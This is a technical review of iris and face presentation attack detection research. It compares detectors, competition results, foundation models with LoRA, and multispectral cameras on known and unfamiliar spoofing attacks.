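D-NetPAD also accepted more than half of the diseased and computer-generated irises, but fewer than half of the artificial eyes.

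The result for lenses is understandable, because manufacturers often design them to look like natural irises. Boyd and colleagues find the result for prints more worrying, because printing traces cover a large part of the image. D-NetPAD had apparently learned to recognise particular attacks rather than what a real iris looks like. The researchers' own detector first learned to reconstruct bona fide irises and then to separate them from attacks, but still accepted 80.9% of the unfamiliar prints.

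The ensemble combines the scores of D-NetPAD, the researchers' own detector and one based on binarised statistical image features. It caught many more prints and post-mortem irises, but it rejected 10% to 16% of bona fide images. D-NetPAD would also have caught more attacks at such a strict threshold, so the table doesn't show that the ensemble is better at separating attacks from bona fide images.

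### New sources and new cameras

In a third experiment, Boyd and colleagues trained on all seven types and tested on the whole LivDet-Iris 2020 collection. Most of its attack types had appeared in training, but its images were collected separately. D-NetPAD accepted 12.1% of the attacks and rejected 0.9% of the bona fide images, which is much worse than in the first experiment but far better than its results on unfamiliar prints or lenses. The test set also contains 81 images of an e-ink display, a type missing from training, but these are only 1.1% of the attacks and can account for little of the increase in error.

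The 12.1% depends heavily on the threshold. Boyd and colleagues also tried a threshold chosen to give 0.2% false alarms on their validation images. With that threshold, the same network accepted 56.8% of the attacks and rejected only 0.02% of the bona fide images.

The experiment does not measure the effect of a new camera, because two of the cameras used for the test images, the LG4000 and the IrisGuard AD100, had also taken many of the training images, and the people, lenses and prints changed as well. The test may also be easier than it looks. The descriptions of the training and test data both list version 3 of a Warsaw collection of post-mortem irises from 42 people, so some of those eyes may appear in both sets, although Boyd and colleagues describe the test set as independent.

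Researchers have tried to design detectors that also work with other cameras. Hoffman, Sharma and Ross (2018) built a network for this purpose and report in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* that it generalises well across datasets. Pal, Sony and Ross (2025), in *A Parametric Approach to Adversarial Augmentation for Cross-Domain Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, change the training images instead. Their network, ADV-GEN, takes an image and the settings for ordinary alterations, such as a shift or rotation, and produces a new version intended to be difficult for the detector. The settings limit how far the new version can depart from a plausible image.

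Pal and colleagues report that their method works on the four collections from the 2017 LivDet-Iris competition and on the 2020 collection. But these collections differ in much more than their cameras. Even IIITD-WVU, the one that deliberately uses different cameras for training and testing, changes the surroundings. To isolate the camera's effect, researchers would have to photograph the same eyes and attack instruments with two cameras, then train on images from one and test on images from the other.

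### What competition entrants knew

The LivDet-Iris competition organisers have gradually told entrants less about the test. The table lists the best entry's error rates for the first four editions, based on the histories in the 2020 and 2023 reports.

| Year | Attacks in the test | What entrants did not know | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Prints, textured lenses | Very little, as the properties of the test images were known | 5.7% | 28.6% |
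| 2015 | Prints, textured lenses | Some of the lens brands | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 2017 | Prints, textured lenses | Some of the attack instruments, in a test with more cameras | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| 2020 | Five types, three of them new to the competition | Nearly everything except the list of types and five examples of each | 59.1% | 0.5% |

The tests became harder, so the rising APCER does not mean that detectors got worse. In MobILive, a separate 2014 competition that used only prints, the best entry had a mean error of 0.25%.

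In 2020 the organisers provided no official training set, so entrants had to find their own data. The winner, from the Universidad de Santiago and the company TOC Biometrics in Chile, used one network for prints and another for textured lenses. The next table shows the share of each attack type accepted by the winner, by the runner-up from Fraunhofer IGD, and by a version of D-NetPAD that Michigan State University supplied as a baseline. The figures come from the 2020 edition of *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*.

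| | Images | Winner | Fraunhofer | D-NetPAD version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints | 1,049 | 23.6% | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Textured lenses | 4,336 | 66.0% | 72.8% | 3.9% |
| E-ink display | 81 | 9.9% | 53.1% | 1.2% |
| Artificial eyes, and prints with lenses or domes on top | 541 | 25.7% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Post-mortem irises | 1,094 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| All attacks | 7,101 | 59.1% | 48.7% | 2.8% |
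| Bona fide images rejected | 5,331 | 0.5% | 11.6% | 1.6% |

The winner's average error was 29.8%, compared with 30.1% for Fraunhofer. Fraunhofer missed fewer attacks but rejected 25 times as many real eyes.

New types of attack explain only part of these errors. The winner accepted two-thirds of the textured lenses, although they were a familiar type of attack and it had trained a network specifically to detect them. It did much better on the e-ink display, which was new to the competition. The organisers suggest other possible reasons, including differences in cameras, surroundings and the quality of the attack instruments.

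Training data also made a large difference. The D-NetPAD version was trained on more than 4,000 attack images from a private collection, including 51 of an e-ink display, and on public images of lenses and post-mortem irises. According to Boyd and colleagues, the organisers excluded the baselines from the ranking because their training data came from the same sources as the test data. The 2.8% therefore measures how well such a network can do on images similar to its training data, not on unknown attacks.

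### Two winners in 2023

The 2023 organisers again provided no training set, only 60 labelled examples. They added synthetic irises made by two image generators, StyleGAN2-ADA and StyleGAN3. They saved each generator at three stages of training, which gave images of low, medium and high quality. For comparison, they asked 300 people recruited online to classify 50 test images each.

The 2023 edition of *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* gives these error rates for the two winning entries and the human participants:

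| | Images | Fraunhofer | Beijing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints | 522 | 0.6% | 22.8% | 30.1% |
| Textured lenses on live eyes | 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.4% |
| E-ink display | 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Artificial eyes, and prints with lenses or domes on top | 266 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Generated, low quality | 2,000 | 30.0% | 95.6% | 33.2% |
| Generated, medium quality | 2,000 | 51.4% | 94.4% | 50.3% |
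| Generated, high quality | 2,000 | 52.5% | 94.9% | 51.1% |
| Bona fide images rejected | 6,500 | 35.4% | 0.1% | 38.4% |
| ACER, weighted by number of images | | 37.31% | 42.65% | 39.68% |
| ACER, equal weight for each type | | 27.30% | 22.15% | 34.17% |

Fraunhofer won the weighted ranking, and the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture won the unweighted one. Generated images made up 6,000 of the 6,832 attacks (88%), so the weighted ranking mostly measured how well the entries detected generated images. Fraunhofer's entry accepted 44.6% of these images as genuine, and the Beijing entry accepted 94.9%.

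The unweighted ranking counted each of the seven rows equally. This gave the generated images three-sevenths of the weight, and Beijing's very low BPCER was enough to put it first. But the four lens images counted as much as 2,000 generated ones. A detector that catches all four could still have a true miss rate of up to 53%, so this competition provides almost no evidence about textured lenses.

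On the 832 images of physical attacks, Fraunhofer missed three and Beijing missed 123. Fraunhofer's error rate on these attacks was 0.36%. The organisers report it as 0.044% because they divided the three errors by all 6,832 attacks. But Fraunhofer also rejected more than a third of real eyes, which would be unacceptable at almost any border gate. Beijing rejected hardly any real eyes but accepted nearly a quarter of the prints.

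People could barely distinguish the better generated images from real eyes. They accepted 62% of the real eyes and 51% of the high-quality generated ones. Their average error in the weighted ranking was still lower than that of every entry except Fraunhofer's. These people had probably never seen such images before, and experts might do better.

The organisers also trained DenseNet-121 with and without images from the two generators. The version trained without them made no errors on physical attacks but accepted between 88% and 97% of the generated irises, depending on the quality group, while the version trained with them accepted at most 0.5%. The first version had also trained on 10,000 computer-generated irises from an older method, which evidently did not help it recognise the new ones. Because the network and the test set stayed the same, this is unusually clear evidence that detection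 depends on whether the network has trained on that kind of attack.

### Payments, morphs and modern lenses in 2025

The 2025 competition had three tasks for software and a separate test of complete systems. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) describes the three tasks:

- The first used private data from PayEye, a company that offers iris payments. The attacks were ones it had observed or expected, such as prints, e-readers and doll eyes.
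- The second used morphed irises, which combine the features of more than one iris in a single image. The University of Notre Dame's *Biometrics Database Release Agreement* confirms that the university produced these images for the competition.
- The third tested whether detectors developed with older lenses could recognise lenses made with modern printing, layering and pigments.

Dermalog, a German biometrics company, won all three tasks and was the only participant in the system test, in which laboratory staff presented attacks to a working device. Michigan State University came second in the first task, and the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi came second in the other two.

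Dermalog's software was 99.99% accurate at catching the modern lenses. Biometric Update reports that the organisers concluded that current technology can detect these lenses, while payment conditions and morphed irises remain difficult. This is compatible with D-NetPAD missing 99.8% of lenses in the leave-one-out test, because D-NetPAD had no textured lenses in its training data, while a commercial developer has good reason to include them. Dermalog's result suggests that a detector can recognise new lens designs once it has learned from enough older ones. The accuracy figure would be more informative alongside the share of real eyes that the software rejected.

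The difficulty of the payment task is more surprising, because earlier competitions had already included prints, e-readers and doll eyes. Something about the payment setting, such as the camera or how people use it, may be responsible, but the task did not vary these separately.

### How much a small training set explains

In *VISER*, Dowling and colleagues also found a large gap between known and unknown attacks. DenseNet-121 had missed 0.7% of known attacks, but it missed an average of 77.8% of attacks of a type left out of training, again at a BPCER of 1%.

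The first network trained on 20,000 images. The second test needed records of human attention, so Dowling and colleagues had only the 765 annotated images for both training and testing. They did not run a test with all attack types on this small collection, so the effect of having fewer images cannot be separated from the effect of an unknown attack.

A detector can miss most unfamiliar textured lenses and prints even when its training set is large. Boyd and colleagues trained each of their detectors on more than 300,000 images, and one of them, D-NetPAD, also had a BPCER close to 1%. It missed 99.8% of unfamiliar textured lenses, compared with 91.7% in *VISER*, and 75.1% of unfamiliar prints, compared with 55.4%. A small training set may matter more for other attack types. Dowling and colleagues' network missed 98.7% of artificial eyes and 83.2% of post-mortem irises, while D-NetPAD missed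 fewer than half of each.

Which images are left out of training can matter even more. *VISER* reports that only 23.4% of prints of textured lenses got past the detector, compared with 97.6% for D-NetPAD. Boyd and colleagues had also removed ordinary prints and lenses, while Dowling and colleagues mention no such step. A network trained on both prints and lenses has a good chance of recognising the two combined.

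The small collection also makes the threshold unreliable. It has only 198 real eyes, so if the test eyes came from these, a 1% limit on wrong rejections allows at most one. One or two unusual eyes could then determine how many attacks the detector misses.

### Eye tracking and large pretrained networks

Dowling and colleagues used the small collection to compare ways of guiding a network's attention. The best method used eye-tracking records of people's first impressions, after removing stray eye movements. The table shows the share of attacks missed at a BPCER of 1%, averaged over 12 training runs. DINOv3 and SigLIP2 are large pretrained networks. Dowling and colleagues left them unchanged and trained a small convolutional network on their features.

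| Type left out | DenseNet-121 | With eye tracking | DINOv3 | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints | 55.4% | 19.2% | 85.7% | 87.6% |
| Diseased eyes | 93.8% | 89.7% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Post-mortem irises | 83.2% | 88.7% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Generated irises | 98.3% | 84.2% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Prints of textured lenses | 23.4% | 39.4% | 58.8% | 64.8% |
| Textured lenses | 91.7% | 85.7% | 71.6% | 89.3% |
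| Artificial eyes | 98.7% | 63.2% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Mean | 77.8% | 67.1% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

Eye tracking reduced the mean by 10.6 percentage points, mostly through better results on prints and artificial eyes. Other versions of the eye-tracking data reduced it by 8 to 9 points. Hand-drawn marks and plain iris masks raised it by 1 to 3 points.

The improvement with eye tracking was statistically significant on four of the seven types, and none of the increases in miss rate was significant. It is less certain that the method would help with an eighth type. When Dowling and colleagues combined the results for the seven types, allowing for differences between them, the estimated miss rate was 67.7% with eye tracking (95% interval 42% to 93%) and 79.5% with ordinary training (54% to 105%). The intervals overlap widely, and the impossible upper limit of 105% is a sign of how little we can infer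 about attacks in general from seven very different results.

The large pretrained networks did better on most types but much worse on the two kinds of print, so their means hardly differed from DenseNet's. Only three of the nine combinations of a pretrained network and a classifier had a lower mean than DenseNet, by at most 1.1 points. An older network, DINOv2, was worse by 15 to 17 points. Dowling and colleagues caution that nobody outside the companies knows whether these networks' original training data included some of the same iris images.

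### Learning only from real irises

*Diff-IrisPAD* applies one-class classification to irises, training only on 28,056 bona fide images. Software crops each image to the iris and makes a degraded copy by adding noise, blurring it and lowering its resolution. A diffusion network, a kind of image generator, then learns to restore the original. During training it receives mixtures of the two versions:

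mixture = (1 − m) × degraded image + m × clean image + random noise

Here m varies between 0 and 1, so at m = 0.5 the mixture contains equal parts of both. The network works on a compressed form of the image to save computation.

At test time, the detector degrades the new image in the same way, restores it, and uses features from a vision transformer to compare the result with the original. A large difference indicates an attack, as in face detectors that reconstruct images. The researchers set the threshold without using any attack images, choosing a value that 10% of bona fide validation images exceeded.

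On new images, the detector rejected 11.2% of real irises and accepted 49.8% of attacks. The paper also tests ordinary detectors on a type of attack left out of their training, though they had trained on other attacks. The table compares *Diff-IrisPAD* with one of these detectors, the convolutional network ResNet50.

| Attack | *Diff-IrisPAD*, accepted | ResNet50 with this type left out, accepted |
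|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 1.0% | 77.6% |
| Fake eyes with add-ons | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| Post-mortem irises | 4.5% | 35.3% |
| Electronic displays | 39.5% | 31.9% |
| Prints combined with displays | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| Prints | 46.7% | 18.4% |
| Contact lenses | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Generated irises | 82.7% | 45.8% |

*Diff-IrisPAD* is much better than ResNet50 on artefacts and post-mortem irises, and it far outperforms two older methods that use only bona fide images. But ResNet50 rejected just 0.5% to 2.1% of real irises in these tests, and its ACER averaged 20.8% over the eight types, against 24.3% for *Diff-IrisPAD*. This does not support the paper's argument that learning only from real irises is better suited to unknown attacks, although ResNet50 had the advantage of a separate threshold for each type.

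The contact lens results agree with the other studies. When the training data contained no lenses, each of the five ordinary detectors in the paper accepted between 96% and 99% of them. Some of the lenses may have been clear, because the paper describes one of its sources as including both soft and textured lenses as attacks. But Boyd and colleagues found similar results using only textured lenses. A lens leaves the rest of the eye unchanged, and its pattern is meant to resemble an iris, so a network that restores iris texture may also restore the lens pattern well.

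### Are diseased and post-mortem eyes attacks?

Boyd and colleagues count diseased eyes as attack instruments because disease can prevent recognition, which someone might exploit to conceal their identity. But the standard defines an attack by its goal, and someone with an eye disease is normally just trying to use the system.

Labelling images by what they show works reasonably well for textured lenses, because the wearer can take them out and try again, but a patient can't remove an eye disease. If a detector learns to reject diseased eyes, its APCER on that category falls, but it turns away more honest people in use. A system could instead check whether the iris is clear enough to recognise and, if not, offer another way to prove identity. That would also deal with concealment, since the person would not get through unidentified.

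It makes sense to include post-mortem eyes in the tests, because a dead person's eye in front of a camera would almost certainly mean an attack, except when investigators use iris recognition to identify a body. However, Boyd and colleagues note that metal retractors are visible in some of the test images. A detector could learn to recognise the retractors and still fail on a post-mortem eye photographed without them.

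The choice of categories can change which method looks best. In *VISER*, three combinations using large pretrained networks had a slightly lower mean miss rate than DenseNet-121, entirely because they rejected more people with eye diseases. Without the diseased eyes, DenseNet's mean would be 75.1%, and all three would be higher, with SigLIP2 at 81.0%.

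## Do large pretrained vision models close the gap?

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad image data so that it can be reused for many tasks. The face attack detectors FLIP, DINOFAS and CP-JEPA use such models, and they did well after training on three or more face datasets. Their results don't show how much the pretrained network contributes by itself, or whether the same approach works for irises.

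The case for foundation models rests on their training data. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images, while the largest of the four training sets in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, from OULU-NPU, has 24,000 video frames. A network trained on images from many cameras and in many settings should be less likely to treat one camera's colours as a sign of an attack.

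Some pretrained vision models, such as DINOv2, learn to produce similar features for altered copies of the same picture, so changes in lighting and small changes in texture should affect those features less. Anand and colleagues argue that this helps a network recognise objects but may suppress the faint traces, such as print artefacts and lens patterns, that an attack detector needs.

### Three ways to reuse a pretrained network

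The simplest way is to freeze the network, which means leaving all its weights unchanged. It turns each image into a list of numbers h, and researchers train only a small classifier on that list:

z = w · h + b

The classifier converts z into the probability that the presentation is bona fide. Training changes only w and b, which together contain about 800 values for the smaller CLIP networks. If pretraining has removed the traces of an attack from h, the classifier can't recover them.

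Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which DINOFAS and CP-JEPA also use, makes limited changes to the network itself. The full formula includes a scaling factor:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

W is the original weight matrix, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. The correction BA is scaled by α/r, so with α = 16 and r = 8, BA is doubled before it is added to W.

The rank r limits what the correction can do. With r = 1, A is a single row, so the correction responds to only one pattern in the layer's input. B is a single column, so the correction can push the output in only one direction. With r = 8, there are eight such pairs of pattern and direction. This keeps the network fairly close to its pretrained state, but one of the eight patterns could still be a shortcut.

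The third way needs no training. A multimodal language model passes the output of an image network to a language model, together with a written question. Researchers can give it a picture of a face and ask whether it shows a real person or an attack.

### Frozen and adapted networks on faces

*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* compares 24 frozen networks. The researchers added a linear classifier to each network and ran the same 16 tests as for DeepPixBiS, training on one dataset at a time. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 networks and adapted each one with LoRA (r = 8, α = 16). The table gives the mean ACER for some of these networks.

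| Network | Weights, billions | Frozen, same dataset | Frozen, other datasets | LoRA, same dataset | LoRA, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B | 5.5 | 1.6% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | 5.9% | 31.5% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.09 | 12.6% | 31.6% | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.63 | 10.5% | 38.7% | 0.7% | 22.7% |
| Image network of LLaVA-NeXT | 0.32 | 17.3% | 38.9% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
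| EVA-CLIP-8B | 8.2 | 10.2% | 37.1% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 5.7% | 41.8% | 0.4% | 29.2% |
| DINOv2-giant | 1.1 | 8.4% | 39.7% | 1.8% | 38.4% |
| ViT-MAE-huge | 0.63 | 16.7% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 38.6% |
| ViT-MSN-base | 0.09 | 46.5% | 56.0% | 2.9% | 38.2% |

The best frozen networks transfer better than DeepPixBiS, which had an error of 43.1% on other datasets, but they still misclassify about a third of presentations from a new dataset.

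The frozen results count against the strong form of the suppression argument. InternViT-6B had not been trained to detect attacks, yet a linear classifier with about 3,200 values separated its features almost perfectly on familiar data, so the traces must have survived pretraining. This may be partly because the network takes images of 448 × 448 pixels, four times as many as most of the others, which preserves finer detail.

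CLIP had lower errors than ViT-MAE, which is another problem for the argument. ViT-MAE learns by filling in the missing pixels of partly hidden images, so its training should preserve more fine texture than CLIP's, which matches pictures with captions. A linear classifier might make poor use of ViT-MAE's features, but CLIP also transferred better after LoRA fine-tuning.

Larger networks do not reliably transfer better either. Among the frozen CLIP networks, the largest transferred worst. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* suggests that ViT-B/32 transfers well because of its coarser patches (32 × 32 pixels). This is unlikely, since ViT-B/16 transferred equally well in the later comparison with patches a quarter of that area.

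LoRA reduced the cross-dataset error of all the networks except InternViT-6B and BEiT-large, 28 of the 30. InternViT-6B had the lowest overall error when frozen but fell to 26th place after adaptation, while LLaVA-NeXT's image network rose from 14th to first. A developer who saved compute by testing only frozen features before choosing a network would have picked one of the worst to adapt.

The 19.8% is also the best of 30 results on the same test data. The median network had a cross-dataset error of 41% when frozen and 35% when adapted with LoRA. FLIP, retrained on one dataset at a time for this comparison, had an error of 22.9%. No frozen network matched FLIP's average over all 16 combinations of training and test data, and only five adapted ones beat it.

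These errors are high partly because each detector was trained on a single dataset. In the CP-JEPA experiments, CLIP with LoRA had a mean HTER of 4.0% after training on three datasets. The choice of dataset also matters. LLaVA-NeXT's image network had an average error of 3.5% over the four test sets when adapted on Replay-Attack and 21.4% when adapted on OULU-NPU, although OULU-NPU has far more varied cameras.

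### Five foundation models on irises

Anand and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on irises, using the large versions of CLIP, EVA02, DINOv2, DINOv3 and OpenVision. They tested each model both frozen, with a small two-layer classifier, and fine-tuned with LoRA. Their 81,024 near-infrared images consist of 38,940 bona fide images, 17,740 of contact lenses, 14,167 computer-generated irises, 8,415 prints and 1,762 diseased eyes.

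They planned 15 test conditions for each model. In four, they left one attack type out of training, counting diseased eyes as a type. In ten, they left out one whole collection. In the last, they trained on all the near-infrared images and tested on 31,200 visible-light images of 55 people. They used the same training settings throughout and did not tune them to any one condition.

The next table gives the D-EERs for unfamiliar attack types and for visible light. Each cell lists the frozen network's result first and LoRA's second.

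| Model | Textured lenses | Prints | Generated irises | Diseased eyes | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.0 / 50.0% | 50.0 / 50.0% | 44.6 / 50.0% | 32.7 / 36.2% | 39.2 / 50.0% |
| EVA02 | 50.0 / 50.3% | 48.1 / 44.6% | 41.7 / 43.3% | 47.5 / 39.4% | 50.0 / 46.6% |
| DINOv2 | 50.0 / 50.0% | 41.2 / 50.0% | 32.5 / 42.8% | 39.0 / 31.2% | 45.6 / 47.1% |
| DINOv3 | 50.0 / 50.0% | 51.7 / 50.0% | 34.8 / 49.7% | 50.0 / 39.3% | 42.3 / 44.0% |
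| OpenVision | 50.0 / 50.0% | 44.7 / 50.0% | 41.4 / 50.0% | 43.3 / 39.7% | 18.1 / 47.7% |

Every version failed on unfamiliar textured lenses. Nine of the ten D-EERs are exactly 50.00%, which would be unlikely if the scores varied smoothly. The detectors probably gave many real eyes and many lenses the same extreme score, so BPCER at a fixed APCER is more informative here. To accept at most 5% of the lenses, the detectors would have to reject 84% to 96% of real eyes, compared with 95% for random guessing.

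Part of the reason is probably that roughly a third of the lens images show clear lenses mislabelled as attacks. A detector that caught every textured lens but scored clear lenses like bare eyes would have a D-EER of about 26%, still far below 50%.

Anand and colleagues held out the corresponding bona fide images along with each attack type, so the real eyes in the print test were unfamiliar too. A follow-up with DINOv3 suggests that this matters. They removed all prints and the whole 2017 Clarkson collection from training, then tested on that collection's prints and real eyes. The D-EER with LoRA was 13.9%, much lower than the 50.0% in the main print test. The follow-up was meant to be harder, but its training data still included real eyes from an older Clarkson collection taken with the same camera model.

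The same follow-up did not help with the lenses in NDCLD15. The D-EER stayed between 49.7% and 50.0%, although real eyes from the same two cameras remained in the training data. D-NetPAD, which is not a foundation model, also missed nearly all unfamiliar textured lenses, so pretraining on general images is not the only possible cause of these failures.

Anand and colleagues include no ordinary iris detector for comparison. In *VISER*, which does include one, a frozen DINOv3 missed almost the same share of unfamiliar attacks, on average, as a DenseNet-121.

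### New iris collections and visible light

LoRA worked much better when only the collection was new. The lowest D-EER was 1.8%, for DINOv2 with LoRA on the 2017 Warsaw collection. That collection contains only prints, and some of the training images came from the same camera model. The table gives the D-EERs of two models on other collections.

| Collection left out | DINOv3, frozen | DINOv3, LoRA | OpenVision, frozen | OpenVision, LoRA |
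|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarkson 2017 | 14.3% | 2.3% | 16.4% | 9.4% |
| NDCLD13 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 22.5% |
| NDCLD15 | 18.1% | 8.3% | 25.4% | 12.9% |
| IIITD-CLI | 27.6% | 14.5% | 31.3% | 20.6% |
| Warsaw diseased eyes | 47.2% | 32.0% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| CASIA, with generated irises | 25.4% | 50.0% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| Synthetic Iris, with generated irises | 50.0% | 47.7% | 49.8% | 50.0% |

The last two rows are partly tests of an unfamiliar attack. Each collection's fake irises were generated with different software, so leaving out one collection also removed the only examples from its generator. LoRA made the CASIA result much worse, which fits the idea that LoRA ties a network more closely to the attacks in its training data.

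Some of the low error rates are misleading. DINOv2 with LoRA had a D-EER of 3.5% on NDCLD13. If half of the "attacks" in that dataset are clear lenses, the detector must have rejected at least 93% of them. It learned to do this from the other collections, which also wrongly label clear lenses as attacks. In use, it would turn away many people who wear ordinary contact lenses.

In visible light, only the frozen OpenVision network kept much of its ability, with a D-EER of 18.1%. At an APCER of 5%, it rejected 45.8% of real eyes. Fine-tuning it with LoRA raised its D-EER to 47.7%. Anand and colleagues describe this test as isolating the change in light, but the camera also changed, and 80% of the test's attacks involve electronic displays, which don't appear in the near-infrared training data.

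When trained on the visible-light images and tested on the near-infrared ones, most models had a D-EER close to 50%. The best, a frozen DINOv2, had a D-EER of 33.0%. The visible-light images came from a single collection, so the poor results could also reflect their lack of variety.

### The separability ratio

Anand and colleagues then examined the features directly, to see whether real eyes and attacks still formed separate groups. Their separability ratio is:

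R = ‖μ_real − μ_attack‖ / (σ_real + σ_attack)

Here μ is the mean feature vector of each class, and σ is the typical distance of its images from that mean. They report how far R falls when the test data change:

drop = (R_familiar − R_new) / R_familiar × 100%

Suppose the two means are 4 units apart and each class has a spread of 1, so R is 2. If, on new data, the means are 3 units apart and each spread is 2, R falls to 0.75, a drop of 62.5%. A negative drop means the classes are further apart on the new data, relative to their spread.

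For unfamiliar textured lenses, R fell by 37% to 58% in the frozen networks and by 79% to 93% in the adapted ones. The adapted networks did not necessarily end up with less separation, because LoRA training normally pushes the classes apart on familiar data, so R starts higher. R could fall by 80% in one network, from 5 to 1, and rise by 100% in another, from 0.5 to 1, and both would end at the same value.

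For prints, R rose in all five frozen networks, yet their D-EERs were between 41% and 52%. The same happened in visible light. Anand and colleagues suggest that the threshold may no longer fit the new scores and propose a separate threshold for each kind of light. But a D-EER already uses the threshold where the two error rates on the test data are equal, so a new threshold could not reduce it.

A better explanation is that the classifier relied on differences that did not separate real eyes from attacks in the new data. On a chart, for example, the two groups might differ from left to right in the training data but from top to bottom in the new data. They may be far apart in both cases, but a classifier that uses only left-right position will confuse them in the new data. Retraining the small classifier with labelled examples of the new data might fix this without changing the large network,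 but it would not help with an attack nobody has seen.

### Cropping the iris and retraining everything

The models still performed poorly on images cropped to the segmented iris. DINOv3 and OpenVision had D-EERs of 42% to 51% on diseased eyes and 40% to 45% in visible light. The frozen OpenVision network's D-EER in visible light rose from 18.1% with the surrounding eye region to 41.4% without it. The network had been relying largely on cues outside the iris, perhaps the texture of a print or display where the skin should be.

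Anand and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. On the 2017 Clarkson collection, it raised DINOv3's D-EER from 2.3% with LoRA to 50.0%, and DINOv2's from 4.8% to 49.8%. In visible light, full fine-tuning lowered DINOv3's D-EER from 42.3% to 21.0%, but DINOv2's was 50.0%.

These results are weak evidence against full fine-tuning in general. In visible light, DINOv2 had a BPCER of 100%, and the confidence interval for its error had zero width. Both would happen if the network gave every image the same score, so the training may have failed. D-NetPAD also started with pretrained weights, and it did far better on a separately collected test set.

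### Where faces and irises agree

LoRA usually helps both face and iris detectors on a new collection of familiar attack types. The best error rate was about 2% for irises and 20% for faces, but the iris detectors were trained on ten collections at a time and the face detectors on only one. When trained on three face datasets, CLIP with LoRA also reached error rates in the low single figures. The iris results also look better because D-EER allows a new threshold for each test, while the face benchmarks used a threshold set on development images.

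Anand and colleagues conclude that LoRA consistently worsens performance on unfamiliar attacks and in visible light, but the results in their table are more mixed. LoRA reduced the error on diseased eyes for four of the five models, and it helped EVA02 with both prints and visible light.

The four face benchmark datasets contain only prints and replays, so they are not enough to determine how well large pretrained models detect unfamiliar attacks. CP-JEPA did well on unfamiliar attacks in SiW-Mv2, but its training data contained similar ones. In the iris collections, by contrast, no other attack closely resembles a textured contact lens on a living eye.

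### Asking a model in words

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues prompted 16 multimodal models to score each face from 0 (definitely an attack) to 1 (definitely bona fide). The best, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, had a mean ACER of 31.1%, and several others had ACERs close to 50%. InternVL3-8B had an ACER of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack, so a good result on one dataset did not guarantee a good result on another. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* reports a mean ACER of 35.3% for a version with 14 billion weights.

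Even these figures depended on labelled data, because the researchers set each threshold using development images from the dataset they tested on. With thresholds from other datasets, the error of FaceLLM-8B, a model specialised in describing faces, rose from 32.2% to 42.4%.

A model's written score might not reflect all the information in the model. Before writing each word, a language model calculates a value for every word it could write. The researchers trained a small classifier on these values for 40 spellings of "yes" and "no". For InternVL3-8B, this reduced the error on the training dataset from 31.3% to 16.2% but raised it on other datasets from 33.4% to 36.0%.

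Training the language model worked better. PADLLM is InternVL3-8B adapted with LoRA on 55,534 questions and answers about OULU-NPU images and a larger set of general descriptions of faces. Its ACER was 3.2% on OULU-NPU and averaged 17.0% on the other three datasets. CLIP ViT-B/32 with LoRA, also trained on OULU-NPU, had a lower mean ACER over all four datasets, 9.1% compared with PADLLM's 13.6%.

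An image network is also much faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per image in the researchers' measurements, compared with 515 for the full language model. PADLLM can explain its decisions in words, which might help a border officer, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations are true.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,557 iris images from IIITD-CLI, about half of them showing patterned lenses. It reports "zero-shot" accuracy, meaning accuracy without training on the task, of 72.0% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 97.3% for DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. DINO has no text component, so it is hard to see how it could name the classes without labelled examples.

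They also trained simple classifiers on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. A linear classifier on features from BLIP-2, another network for images and text, was 99.6% accurate. This matches the nearly perfect results of older iris detectors, but the test used a familiar attack from the same dataset, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects new lenses. The table also gives identical figures in all eight columns for three different networks, so some of its entries are probably wrong.

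### Adding wavelengths

A larger network can't use information that the camera didn't record. *SpectraIrisPAD* (Ramachandra and Venkatesh, 2025) therefore combines a foundation model with a custom camera that photographs the eye at five near-infrared wavelengths, from 800 to 980 nanometres. Natural iris tissue, printed paper and contact lens pigment reflect these wavelengths in different proportions, so two materials that look equally bright at one wavelength may look clearly different at another.

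The detector processes each of the five images with DINOv2. It adds a learned list of numbers that identifies the wavelength, and combines a summary of the whole image with the average of its 256 patches, so that both overall shape and fine texture can affect the decision. Training changes the last block of DINOv2 separately for each wavelength. Each image then produces its own probability of an attack, and the detector takes a weighted average:

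P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₅P₅

The weights depend on how accurate each wavelength was on development images. If the weights are equal and the five probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the attack, but it would have missed it using only the first two images.

Ramachandra and Venkatesh collected 18,848 images, 3,535 of them bona fide. The attacks include prints, an e-reader display and five textured lenses. They report that the detector consistently outperformed D-NetPAD, ADV-GEN and a CLIP-based detector on attacks left out of training. This is consistent with the results for faces, where extra sensors for heat and depth revealed attacks that a greyscale image did not.

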